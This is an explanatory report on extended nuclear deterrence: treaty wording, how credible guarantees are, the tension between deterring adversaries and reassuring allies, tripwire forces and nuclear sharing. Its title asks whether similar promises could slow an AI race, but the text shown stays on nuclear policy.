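# Extended nuclear deterrence, security guarantees to non-nuclear states, and whether similar promises could slow an AI race

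## What does a nuclear guarantee promise?

Extended nuclear deterrence is the practice by which a state with nuclear weapons threatens retaliation to prevent an attack on another state, usually an ally that has none. The United States adopted it early in the Cold War, when Soviet ground forces seemed able to overrun Western Europe, and later extended it to allies in Asia and the Pacific. It wanted to prevent wars and to convince the countries it protected that they did not need nuclear weapons of their own. The promise is difficult to keep because defending an ally against an adversary that can strike back would expose the protecting state's own cities to attack.

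To deter people is to convince them that an action will do them more harm than good. A state can deter an attack by denial, which means making the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which means threatening harm that the attacker would suffer even if its troops won. Nuclear weapons deter mainly by threatening punishment. A state practises direct deterrence when it deters attacks on itself. Extended deterrence involves a guarantor that makes a promise, a protected state that receives it, and an adversary whose attack both want to prevent. The promise works only as far as people believe it. Its credibility is the probability that a given audience, whether the adversary or the protected state, assigns to the guarantor keeping its word.

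Most of the time, no state is preparing an attack. When a possible attacker does not prepare one because it expects bad consequences, scholars call this general deterrence. Immediate deterrence occurs when a threat holds back a state that is seriously considering force. A peacetime guarantee aims at general deterrence. Its successes are hard to identify because a state that was deterred behaves the same way as one that never meant to attack.

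A nuclear-armed state's protection is popularly called a "nuclear umbrella", a phrase with no fixed legal meaning. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, traced its apparent first use in the Congressional Record to 1959, when a senator used it to explain why Western Europe spent so little on its own defence. She defined a nuclear umbrella alliance as a formal, positive security guarantee that a nuclear power extends to another sovereign state. "Formal" limits the term to written treaties, and "positive" limits it to promises of help rather than restraint. A "guarantee" commits the parties to mutual or collective defence, which excludes pacts that offer only consultation or apply only to one named enemy. The guarantor must have nuclear weapons, but the treaty need not mention them. By this definition, Rapp-Hooper found 54 umbrella relationships since 1945, of which the United States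 had extended 35, the Soviet Union or Russia 14 and the United Kingdom five.

### Stronger and weaker promises

The strongest promise is a defence treaty backed by standing nuclear arrangements. In the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance of the United States and Canada with most of Europe, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to deliver, and the allies discuss nuclear policy in a joint body. A defence treaty without such arrangements promises the same help but leaves the guarantor in sole control of the weapons and the plans. The American alliances in Asia have been closer to this model, though the United States has added consultations over the years.

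Assurances are political promises and rank below the treaties. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state that is attacked or threatened. Nuclear powers have given these to non-nuclear states in general, through United Nations resolutions or their own declarations, and Rapp-Hooper judges them weak and diffuse. A negative security assurance is a promise not to attack a state, or not to use nuclear weapons against it. It is the least demanding promise to keep, because the state giving it only has to refrain from acting, and it offers no help against anyone else. The Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which accompanied Ukraine's surrender of the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, belongs among the assurances.

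Some relationships do not fit the ladder well. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1954 to 1979, and has since kept close military ties without a treaty duty to fight. The political scientist Brett Benson calls this a "probabilistic commitment". Rapp-Hooper leaves it out of her count but allows that such ties may still send a strong deterrent signal. The ladder ranks promises by their form, and an informal commitment to a place the guarantor cares about could well be more believable than a treaty with a country that matters less to it.

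### The words of the treaties

Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in April 1949, is the best known of the treaty promises. The United States made similar promises to South Korea in a 1953 mutual defence treaty and to Japan in the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960).

| Treaty and article | Attack that brings it into play | What each party undertakes |
|---|---|---|
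| NATO, Article 5 | An armed attack on any party in Europe or North America | To treat the attack as one against all, and to assist with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force |
| US–Japan, Article V | An armed attack on either party in territory under Japan's administration | To regard the attack as dangerous to its own peace and safety, and to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitutional provisions and processes |
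| US–South Korea, Article III | An armed attack on either party's territory in the Pacific area | The same formula of danger and common action, in line with its constitutional processes |

The European text sounds firmer because it treats an attack on one member as an attack on all and, unlike the two Asian articles, mentions armed force. The Japanese treaty is also lopsided, since Japan has no duty to defend American soil and instead gives the United States the use of bases under Article VI. NIDS (2021), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, therefore distinguishes the territory the alliance defends, which is the territory Japan administers, from the wider area for whose security American forces may use the bases, which under Article VI covers the whole Far East.

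The differences among the three articles matter less in law than they seem to. All three leave each government to decide what it will do, and Rapp-Hooper, drawing on the legal scholar Michael Glennon, treats them as equivalent in how specific and how automatic they are. None of them mentions nuclear weapons or obliges the United States to use them, or to use force at all. "As it deems necessary" could cover a full-scale war or a shipment of supplies.

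The American government said openly, from the day the North Atlantic Treaty's text became public, that an attack on an ally would not automatically put the United States at war. Secretary of State Dean Acheson explained that day that only Congress could declare war. At Senate hearings a month later, he was asked whether the treaty obliged the president to use nuclear weapons on behalf of European allies. He answered that Article 5 did not alter the constitutional positions of president and Congress in any way. Asked whether anything in it could lead to an automatic declaration of war, he replied, "Unequivocally, 'no'." A 1979 report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reached the same conclusion about every mutual security treaty then in force. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, promised immediate assistance but likewise let each member choose the means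 it considered necessary.

Ordinary military alliances tend to be more exact about the threat they are meant to meet. Rapp-Hooper compared nuclear guarantees with 234 other defence pacts and found that 95 of those pacts specified a threat, whereas the guarantees almost never did. One guarantee that did was the Sino-Soviet treaty of 1950, which named Japan. The guarantees also last about four decades on average, compared with two for the other pacts. A third of the guarantees began with no end date, compared with 4 per cent of the other pacts.

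There are reasons to leave a nuclear guarantee vague. An exact list of the attacks that would bring a response also shows an adversary which attacks would not, and the adversary could exploit those gaps a little at a time. Vague wording can also stay useful after the circumstances of its signing have changed, which matters if the alliance is to last for generations. Against this, the strategist Richard Betts has argued that deterrence should be ambiguous only when it is a bluff. Vagueness also feeds two fears among allies: the protected state's fear of abandonment, in which the guarantor finds a reason to stay out, and the guarantor's fear of entrapment in an ally's war. Rapp-Hooper argues that vague wording can increase the guarantor's fear even though it leaves a way out, because the guarantor feels pressure to step in during a crisis when nobody is sure what it promised.

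If the treaties do not contain the nuclear promise, it comes from what governments declare and what their armed forces prepare to do. *Preventing the Nuclear Jungle* (Bradley 2024) collects recent examples of such declarations. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep its extended deterrence commitments "strong and credible". NATO stated in its annual report for the same year that it would remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, South Korea affirmed its reliance on the American deterrent, and Australia's defence review of that year described that deterrent as the country's best protection against nuclear escalation. Forces, exercises and consultations back these declarations by making a nuclear response possible.

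Even these statements stop short of a pledge to use the weapons. Rühle (2026), who spent more than thirty years on NATO's staff, writes in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that under this policy Washington only keeps open the possibility of a nuclear response if someone attacks an ally. He considers "nuclear guarantee" the wrong name for it. The term is too well established to give up, but he is right about what the policy promises. In practice, a government can also reword or drop a declaration about nuclear weapons overnight without changing the treaty, whereas leaving the North Atlantic Treaty (Article 13) or the treaty with Japan (Article X) requires a year's notice.

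### Who has a guarantee today

Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a survey that measures states against the treaty banning nuclear weapons, counts 33 umbrella states. Thirty-two are aligned with the United States and one, Belarus, with Russia. The American group consists of NATO's 29 members without nuclear weapons of their own, plus Australia, Japan and South Korea. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, had also expected this group to number 32 once Sweden joined NATO.

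The states under Russia's nuclear protection are harder to count. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*, an undated page from the same survey project, lists both Armenia and Belarus. Rühle would exclude even Belarus, arguing that its government seems to have little say over the arrangement, and he regards the United States as the only country that officially extends its deterrent to others. Rapp-Hooper goes by treaty texts and counts five states in Russia's post-Soviet alliance as protected, including Armenia and Belarus.

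Rapp-Hooper's method also adds the Philippines to the states under the American umbrella, because its 1951 defence treaty with the United States uses the same language as the American treaty with Australia and New Zealand from the same year. Norwegian People's Aid counts Australia as an umbrella state but not the Philippines. Since the treaty wording is identical, the difference must lie in policy, and Australia has publicly built its defence on the American nuclear deterrent.

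### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every protected state has also made a promise, in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members agree not to acquire such weapons and to accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. By Norwegian People's Aid's count, five states were outside the treaty at the end of 2025: India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and South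 Sudan, which does not. The treaty does not commit anyone to defend a country that forgoes nuclear weapons. Allies of the United States could look to their alliance for defence, while other members had only the assurances.

### Two jobs

A guarantee is therefore meant both to deter the adversary from attacking and to persuade the protected state that it can do without a bomb. The second aim is called reassurance, or simply assurance. Bradley, an analyst at the American military command responsible for nuclear forces, describes reassurance as a main purpose of the nuclear umbrella. She says the umbrella allowed allies to set aside nuclear ambitions and join the NPT, which is also the official American view. This claim needs testing, since a country that didn't want nuclear weapons would have joined anyway.

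Deterring an adversary and reassuring an ally require very different amounts of credibility. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister whom Rapp-Hooper quotes, thought that a 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, while reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. His figures are not measurements, but simple arithmetic shows how the lower one could be right. Suppose an adversary would gain *G* from a successful attack, would lose *L* if the guarantor retaliated, and puts the probability of retaliation at *p*. On average, the adversary gains from attacking only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so any *p* above *G*/(*G* + *L*) should deter it. If it would lose nineteen times as much from nuclear retaliation as it would gain from a successful attack, that threshold is one in twenty, or 5 per cent.

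For the protected state, the same 5 per cent means a 95 per cent chance that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons if deterrence failed. On a strictly rational view, those odds should not trouble an ally whose enemy has decided against attacking, but the ally cannot see the enemy's calculation. It has to guess at the gain, the loss and the probability, and it suffers the invasion if it guesses wrongly. The economist Thomas Schelling valued uncertainty as a means of deterrence. Bradley notes that a threat that leaves something to chance may restrain an adversary, but that allies do not want their security to depend on chance.

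So a guarantee can deter attack and still fail to persuade the protected state that it doesn't need its own nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid reports that discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified during 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. All four have American nuclear guarantees, and no adversary has invaded any of them since its guarantee began.

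## Why is the promise hard to believe?

When the allies signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, the Soviet Union had not yet tested an atomic bomb, so the United States could promise to use nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe without exposing its own cities to nuclear retaliation. During the 1950s the Soviet Union acquired hydrogen bombs, long-range bombers and finally intercontinental missiles, and the promise became far more dangerous to keep. Once the Soviet arsenal had caught up, a threat of all-out retaliation for an attack on Europe was hard to believe, because the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States (Dodge 2022, *Alliance Politics in a Multipolar World*). James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, wrote in 1974 that all-out retaliation "would be utter folly" unless the enemy had attacked American or allied cities. In 1979 Henry Kissinger, by then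 out of office, called it absurd to rest Western strategy on "the threat of mutual suicide".

The end of the American nuclear monopoly explains when the doubts began, but not why people doubted promises to allies more than direct deterrence. Soviet missiles would have fallen on American cities whether the United States was retaliating for an attack on Chicago or on Paris, yet hardly anyone doubted that it would retaliate for Chicago. Schelling explained the difference in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, he wrote, yet he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. People expect armed forces to defend their homeland even when the effort is futile. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first calculated whether this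 was the right policy. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, however, was a policy, which a government can reconsider.

*Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the same difference in terms of stakes. A war would threaten the protected state's existence and probably the aggressor's, but the guarantor could survive by staying out. In *Healey is Wrong*, Santoro and Glosserman (2016) quote a Chinese strategist who said that territory in East Asia was China's vital interest, while the United States' interest there was the credibility of its promises.

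Schelling thought that the guarantor had to give up some of its choice in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy no longer has to guess whether it will. American deterrence overseas, he wrote, depends on "surrendering and destroying options" that would look too attractive in an emergency. A public declaration can remove a little of that choice. In October 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, requiring "a full retaliatory response". This threat was hard to reconcile with his administration's policy of proportionate response. Schelling still found it "not entirely incredible", because stating it must have made such a reaction somewhat more likely. But he doubted that a cautious government could achieve much by words alone,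 since the Soviet Union would expect it to reconsider when the time came.

### De Gaulle's question

French President Charles de Gaulle raised the problem with President Kennedy when Kennedy visited Paris from 31 May to 2 June 1961. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, de Gaulle argued that the allies had organised NATO around an American nuclear monopoly that no longer existed. Because each superpower could now destroy the other, he said, the United States would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons. He thought it would do so only if it felt its own territory directly threatened, and he expected the same of the Soviet Union and of France, which was already building its own bomb.

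Kennedy replied that the defence of Europe and the defence of the United States were the same thing, because losing Europe's resources and manpower to an enemy would mean certain defeat. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," but asked whether one could be certain. He wanted to know at what point the United States would decide that the situation called for nuclear weapons, and added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either. The released record does not contain the question that popular accounts attribute to de Gaulle, whether Kennedy would trade New York for Paris, although the American government has withheld several passages.

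De Gaulle's remark that he would not know either points to a problem beyond suspected bad faith. A president can be sincere and still be unable to say what he would do in a crisis that has not happened, let alone what his successors would do. Freedman, a British historian of strategy, makes a similar point about Donald Trump, who said in February 2025 that he supported Article 5 but did not think there would be any reason for it. Freedman writes that such statements give little guidance to what Trump would do at "a moment of truth".

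Kennedy countered by asking why Germans should trust a French promise if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic, so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than the United States did to France's. By this reasoning, credibility is a matter of degree. The French general Pierre Gallois went further. He thought that no aggressor would take seriously a threat made on behalf of a protégé, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle’s Force de Dissuasion* reported in the 1960s.

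Schelling's account of Hungary in 1956 suggests that Gallois asked for too much. In Schelling's view, Western governments did not think a war would hurt them more than the Soviet bloc, but they stayed out because a Soviet military reaction was likely enough to make Hungary not worth the risk. However, the Soviet Union was acting in its own sphere, where outsiders could easily believe it would fight.

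The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press wrote in 2026 that it is "no longer sensible" for the United States to wage a major nuclear war for distant allies. Rühle replies that no president would agree to trade New York for London or Seoul, and that extended deterrence has lasted because nobody defined it in such absolute terms. His reply leaves open how a response that a president might well refuse to order can deter anyone, and how likely that response has to be to do so.

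### How much belief is enough?

A simple model, with illustrative numbers, shows the calculation behind Healey's 5 per cent. If the adversary would gain *G* if the guarantor did not retaliate and lose *C* if it did, the adversary does better to hold back when the probability of retaliation, *p*, is above *G*/(*G* + *C*). With a *G* of 1 and a *C* of 19, that threshold is 5 per cent. If the adversary wants its prize more, so that *G* is 5 and *C* is still 19, the threshold rises to about 21 per cent. The guarantor's own losses are not in the formula and matter only because they lower *p*. Schelling made the same point: a threat can work however much carrying it out would hurt the state making it, as long as the other side believes it.

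The protected state has to weigh the risk of relying on the promise against the losses from building its own bomb. Let *a* be the chance of an attack, *q* the chance that the guarantor helps, and *L* the loss if it does not. The expected loss from relying on the promise is then *a*(1 − *q*)*L*. Let *K* be the expected loss from building a bomb, including money, sanctions and the danger of provoking an attack before the weapon is ready. The state should rely on the promise as long as *a*(1 − *q*)*L* is less than *K*, which means *q* must be above 1 − *K*/(*aL*). If *a* is 0.1, *L* is 100 and *K* is 0.5, the state needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of help.

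That matches Healey's figure for reassuring the Europeans. Dodge traces the remark to Healey's 1989 memoir, *The Time of My Life*. In the model, the gap arises because the adversary would risk a huge loss for a modest gain, while the ally can insure itself against a huge loss at the modest cost of a bomb. But the ally's figure depends heavily on the danger it faces and the cost of a bomb.

| Chance of attack (*a*) | Cost of own bomb (*K*) | Chance of help needed (*q*), with *L* = 100 |
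|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | above 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | above 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | above 50% |
| 0.1 | 5 | above 50% |

A guarantor can therefore keep an ally from building a bomb without becoming more trustworthy, either by making an attack less likely or by making the bomb more expensive.

The model's main fault is that it treats *a*, the chance of an attack, as fixed. In practice *a* should fall as *p* rises, and once *p* is safely above the threshold, *a* should be close to zero and the ally should need little further reassurance. Healey's figure of 95 per cent makes sense only because the ally cannot see the adversary's calculation and has to allow for deterrence failing.

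The model also overstates the value of a national bomb by assuming it would remove the danger completely, and the value of the guarantee by assuming help would prevent the whole loss. Santoro and Glosserman quote a Japanese participant in a strategic discussion who was confident that Washington would respond to a North Korean attack, but said, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." Suppose an attack would do damage worth 10 even if help came. With a one-in-ten chance of attack, an ally certain of help would still lose 1 on average, twice the cost of the bomb in the first row.

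In 2016, Santoro and Glosserman concluded that the United States should work on deterring its competitors, because its allies already trusted it. Freedman writes that Trump's known interest during his first term in leaving NATO has since shaken confidence in American help. But Santoro and Glosserman were right that an ally can trust its guarantor and still fear an attack.

Researchers also can't measure *q* by asking the protected state. Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, points out that protected states always have a reason to say they are not reassured, because complaining may bring them more protection. Some of the gap between 5 and 95 per cent could therefore reflect bargaining.

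### Abandonment and entrapment

Past behaviour gives allies some reason to fear abandonment. Narang cites one count in which states honoured their alliance commitments less than 75 per cent of the time, and an older estimate that they failed to defend their allies about 75 per cent of the time. Neither figure is about nuclear retaliation, and both probably understate how reliable alliances are, because an adversary is more likely to attack when it expects the target's ally to stay out.

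The guarantor has the opposite fear, entrapment, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1984 that easing one of these fears tends to worsen the other. A firm promise reassures the protected state but also lets it take more risks that could draw the guarantor into a war. Schelling's example is Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan held in the 1950s. Chiang moved a large part of his best troops there. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and would probably have left the United States no choice but to help them. Schelling thought the move shrewd. It also made the American commitment more believable, because backing out would have been so difficult, but Chiang had chosen where the United States would probably have to fight.

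In Paris, Kennedy and de Gaulle disagreed over a measure that affected both fears, an American plan to raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Kennedy explained that some American companies and battalions in Europe had these weapons, so a local clash, for example over Berlin, might lead to their use. He wanted better control over the weapons and denied that he was reducing the American commitment. De Gaulle took the plan to mean that the United States had now decided not to use them in some cases.

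Protected states can also fear entrapment. De Gaulle worried that the superpowers might fight with short-range nuclear weapons and devastate Western and Central Europe while their own territories went unharmed. He wasn't convinced that such a war would stay limited, but the possibility that it might did not reassure Europeans. A response small enough for an American president to order could still destroy the country he was defending. Healey recalled in a WGBH interview that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had wanted to defend Europe without nuclear weapons, while the Germans wanted to keep the threat of massive retaliation. Healey described NATO's doctrine of flexible response as his own attempt at a compromise.

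### A threat the adversary can avoid

A credible threat may not restrain an adversary that doubts it will be safe if it does not attack. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, wrote that a threat works only with "the corresponding assurance" that compliance will prevent the harm. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, quotes his example that "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if the other person also believes that stopping will save him.

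*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that coercion can fail because of an "assurance dilemma". Whatever a state does to make its threats more severe and credible also makes its promise of restraint less believable. The target may then defy the threat because it expects to be punished either way. According to the publisher's description of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also argues that an assurance's credibility depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

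To include this in the threshold model, suppose the adversary expects the guarantor to attack with probability *r* even if the adversary stays quiet, and that such an attack would also cause it to lose *C*. It now holds back only if *p* is above (*G* + *rC*)/(*G* + *C*). With *G* = 1 and *C* = 19 as before, an *r* of 10 per cent raises the threshold from 5 to 14.5 per cent, and an *r* of 50 per cent raises it to 52.5 per cent. New forces near the adversary's border may therefore raise *p* without improving deterrence, if they also convince the adversary that an attack is coming.

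Pauly's evidence comes from efforts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear programmes. These states had to surrender something valuable and then trust the coercer not to ask for more. A guarantor deterring an invasion asks only that the adversary leave its neighbour alone, so the dilemma should usually be milder. Convincing allies is a separate problem for the guarantor. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the promise to an adversary, "if you comply, I will not harm you", from the promise to an ally, "I will defend you". Steps that make the promise to the ally more believable can make the one to the adversary less so.

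### Does reputation carry from one crisis to another?

Kennedy also told de Gaulle that the United States had still been isolationist well into the Second World War but had "moved in unhesitatingly" when the Korean War came, and that this should give its allies confidence. He was assuming that others can judge from a state's conduct in one place what it would do elsewhere. Schelling thought so too, arguing in *Arms and Influence* that few places are worth a serious war in themselves, but that defending them protects a country's commitments in other parts of the world. On this view, a guarantor's reputation gives it a reason to fight for an ally that would otherwise matter little to it.

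Two later books disputed this. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its opponents are pleased and credit the situation, so they don't conclude that it is weak. But if a guarantor abandons an ally, its other allies are alarmed and blame its character. If Mercer is right, a guarantor can easily lose a good reputation among the states it protects but can hardly earn one, which might be another reason why reassuring them is so hard.

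Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the current power and interests of the state making it, and pay little attention to its past conduct. During the Berlin crises, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev let his deadlines pass, yet Western governments continued to take his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew. If Press is right, fighting for a minor ally does little to convince adversaries that the guarantor would defend its major allies. The guarantor then has one less reason to defend the minor ally, which makes its promise to that ally harder to believe.

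The replies have been largely statistical. Narang lists Douglas Gibler's 2008 work and a 2012 study by Mark Crescenzi and colleagues among those that found that states damage their reputations when they violate alliance commitments. Narang also cites Press among those who found that this damage does not arise in every setting. The two sides partly measure different things. A state that breaks a signed treaty gives other governments information about its treaties, while a state that backs down in a dispute where it had promised nothing may only show that it did not care much about that dispute.

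Allies do watch what their guarantor does elsewhere. Dodge (2024) found from interviews that one of allies' concerns was whether the United States would stand firm in supporting Ukraine, which has no American guarantee, or let Russia's nuclear threats deter it. But Santoro and Glosserman reported that allied trust had survived American hesitation over Libya and a reversal over Syria. The cases may differ because Ukraine's enemy is also the main threat to NATO's eastern members. Those members can learn much more from Washington's conduct over Ukraine than over Syria about how it currently responds to Russian nuclear threats, which Press would also expect them to care about.

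### Why was the guarantee believed more in Asia?

Some allies doubted the American promise more than others. Narang asks why it seemed to convince Japan, South Korea and Taiwan when it had failed to convince Britain and France, which built their own bombs. South Korea and Taiwan don't fit this contrast well, because both began nuclear weapons programmes of their own.

Narang argues that a guarantee should be more believable if the treaty states precisely when it applies, links it to benefits such as trade or aid, and sets up joint commands, plans or bases. Such provisions take effort to negotiate and carry out, so a state that meant to break its word would be less willing to accept them. Narang tested the idea on 64 states that had defence pacts with a nuclear power between 1950 and 2001. States whose pacts set up deeper military institutions were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Those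 whose pacts had more precise conditions tended to spend less on defence, though this result was statistically weak. He described the results as preliminary, and his models accounted for few other explanations.

These results do not solve his puzzle. He did not compare Europe and Asia directly, and he describes NATO as much more precise and institutionalised than the bilateral pacts, so his theory should predict more confidence in Europe. The puzzle may also be smaller than it seems. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before the North Atlantic Treaty, so that decision is not evidence that it distrusted the treaty. Most of NATO's other European members never built nuclear weapons.

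The guarantor's own vulnerability, the reason de Gaulle gave in Europe, may be a better explanation. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no missile that could reach the American mainland until about 1980, and North Korea had no nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The United States could therefore defend an Asian ally against either of them at less risk to its own cities, although the Soviet Union also threatened Japan. When North Korea began developing the means to strike the American homeland in the early 2000s, allies in Northeast Asia began to worry that the United States might separate its security from theirs, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2025).

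## What do guarantors do to make it believable?

A guarantor whose own cities are exposed to attack has two ways to show in peacetime that it would still fight for an ally. It can "tie its hands" by making it harmful to itself to back out later, for example by signing a public treaty, or it can "sink costs" by spending money it would be unlikely to spend on a bluff, for example on a base abroad. The soldiers who live at the base may also tie its hands, because an invader would have to kill some of them. The United States has tried both, and has also put nuclear bombs in allied countries, planned smaller nuclear strikes and brought allies into its nuclear planning.

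### Treaties

As Acheson told the Senate, the North Atlantic Treaty does not commit the United States to go to war automatically. It still constrains a president, though less strictly, because ignoring an attack on a member would break a public promise, and American voters or other allies could punish him for it. Political scientists call these penalties "audience costs".

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that such costs would stop a reluctant leader from backing out. They point out that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its post-war treaties. Politicians can use loopholes to justify breaking a commitment, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. Surveys they cite found that a president who explains a retreat well can avoid much of the public's disapproval.

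A treaty seems to move American opinion a little. In survey results in Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), respondents were about 5 percentage points more likely to support defending a country if it had an alliance with the United States. Approval by the UN Security Council had about the same effect. A shift of that size may matter when opinion is evenly divided, but it would do little to reassure an ally whose survival depended on it.

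DiGiuseppe and Shea argue that a treaty alone is not enough to convince the ally either. They expect protected states to rely on the United States, and to spend less on their own forces, only if Washington adds other signals of support. If they are right, an ally that keeps arming itself may be reacting to the lack of those signals rather than to the wording of its treaty.

### Troops in the path of an attack

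A tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion but is supposed to deter one, because the invader would have to kill the guarantor's soldiers and could then expect the guarantor to fight. Schelling's example was West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, where the Western allies had about 12,000 soldiers, 7,000 of them American. He asked what so few could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and he thought their deaths would force the United States to keep fighting.

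Reiter and Poast reply that soldiers' deaths do not always have this effect. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. The United States also withdrew its forces after losing peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. None of these men died defending a treaty ally against invasion, so the cases are weak evidence of how the United States would respond to deaths in Berlin or Seoul.

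Reiter and Poast also object that an attacker may expect the guarantor to be furious and still hope to seize territory and dig in before reinforcements arrive. The guarantor would then have to fight a long war, with heavy losses, to take it back. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast therefore want forces large enough to change the local military balance. That would be deterrence by denial, which depends less on what a president decides after the attack.

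They support this with a comparison from Korea. North Korea did not attack in 1949, when the United States had a substantial force in the South, but it did in 1950, when only a small one remained. The timing fits their argument, but in those months the Communists also won the Chinese civil war, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Stalin came to support an invasion.

The archives have also weakened Schelling's case about Berlin. According to Reiter and Poast, they show that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin. In the summer of 1961, Warsaw Pact officials discussed how NATO would react if they closed the border, and whether they could deter NATO. So the garrison did not stop a planned attack, though it may still have contributed to general deterrence, which is hard to determine from the archives.

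Surveys have found a small tripwire effect. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, reports two experiments in which Americans read about hypothetical attacks on their troops overseas. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to want revenge more than to protect their country's reputation. In the results on Hot Air, having either a few thousand or tens of thousands of American troops in the victim country raised support for intervention by about 3 percentage points. If voters hardly respond to the number of soldiers, the case for a larger force has to rest on what it could do in battle.

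Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022), in *Under the Umbrella*, measured support for nuclear retaliation by showing 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. They chose a scenario in which people were especially likely to want nuclear retaliation, but support was low in all three countries. It rose when North Korea had used nuclear weapons first, but remained limited, and the deaths of American troops did not make Americans any more likely to demand a nuclear response.

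This counts against the idea that a tripwire leads straight to nuclear retaliation, but the deaths could still bring the United States into a conventional war that later becomes nuclear. Voters also don't order nuclear strikes, though Allison and colleagues expect that leaders with time to think would consider how their own public and foreign governments might react. The low support in Japan and South Korea also means that the guarantor cannot assume the people it protects would want it to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

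Allied officials and experts may judge deployments differently from American voters. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe about tripwires, forces able to fight, temporary shows of force, and forces kept offshore. The experts felt safest with forces able to fight, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment. This supports Reiter and Poast's preference for larger forces, though the survey addressed a separate question, what reassures allies.

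In *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, Mastro doubts that the result applies in Asia. She argues that being in danger makes a force a tripwire, whatever its size, and that its strength means little unless compared with the enemy's. A short naval or air operation near China can be dangerous enough to show resolve, whereas Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg assumed that temporary operations carried little risk.

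In 2026 the United States began to reduce its forces in Europe. Kochis's *American Presence Eastern Europe Remains Irreplaceable* says the cancellation of a rotation of 4,000 soldiers to Eastern Europe left allies anxious. In May, European allies told reporters that the Pentagon would also shrink the forces it would rush to Europe in a crisis. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warned that a president without enough conventional forces would have to concede Russian gains or "leap to the nuclear rung". The Trump administration says its commitment to Europe is undiminished.

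### Nuclear bombs on allied soil

The United States first deployed nuclear weapons abroad in 1954 and has since kept them in 14 countries. Weapons near the front could make the promise more believable because an advancing enemy might force the president to choose between using them and losing them. Under nuclear sharing, American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime, and in a war allied pilots would deliver them if the president released them. South Korea never had such an arrangement, and American forces kept full control of the weapons there until the United States withdrew them in the early 1990s. Lind and Press (2025) write that South Korea has since depended mainly on high-yield weapons based far from the peninsula.

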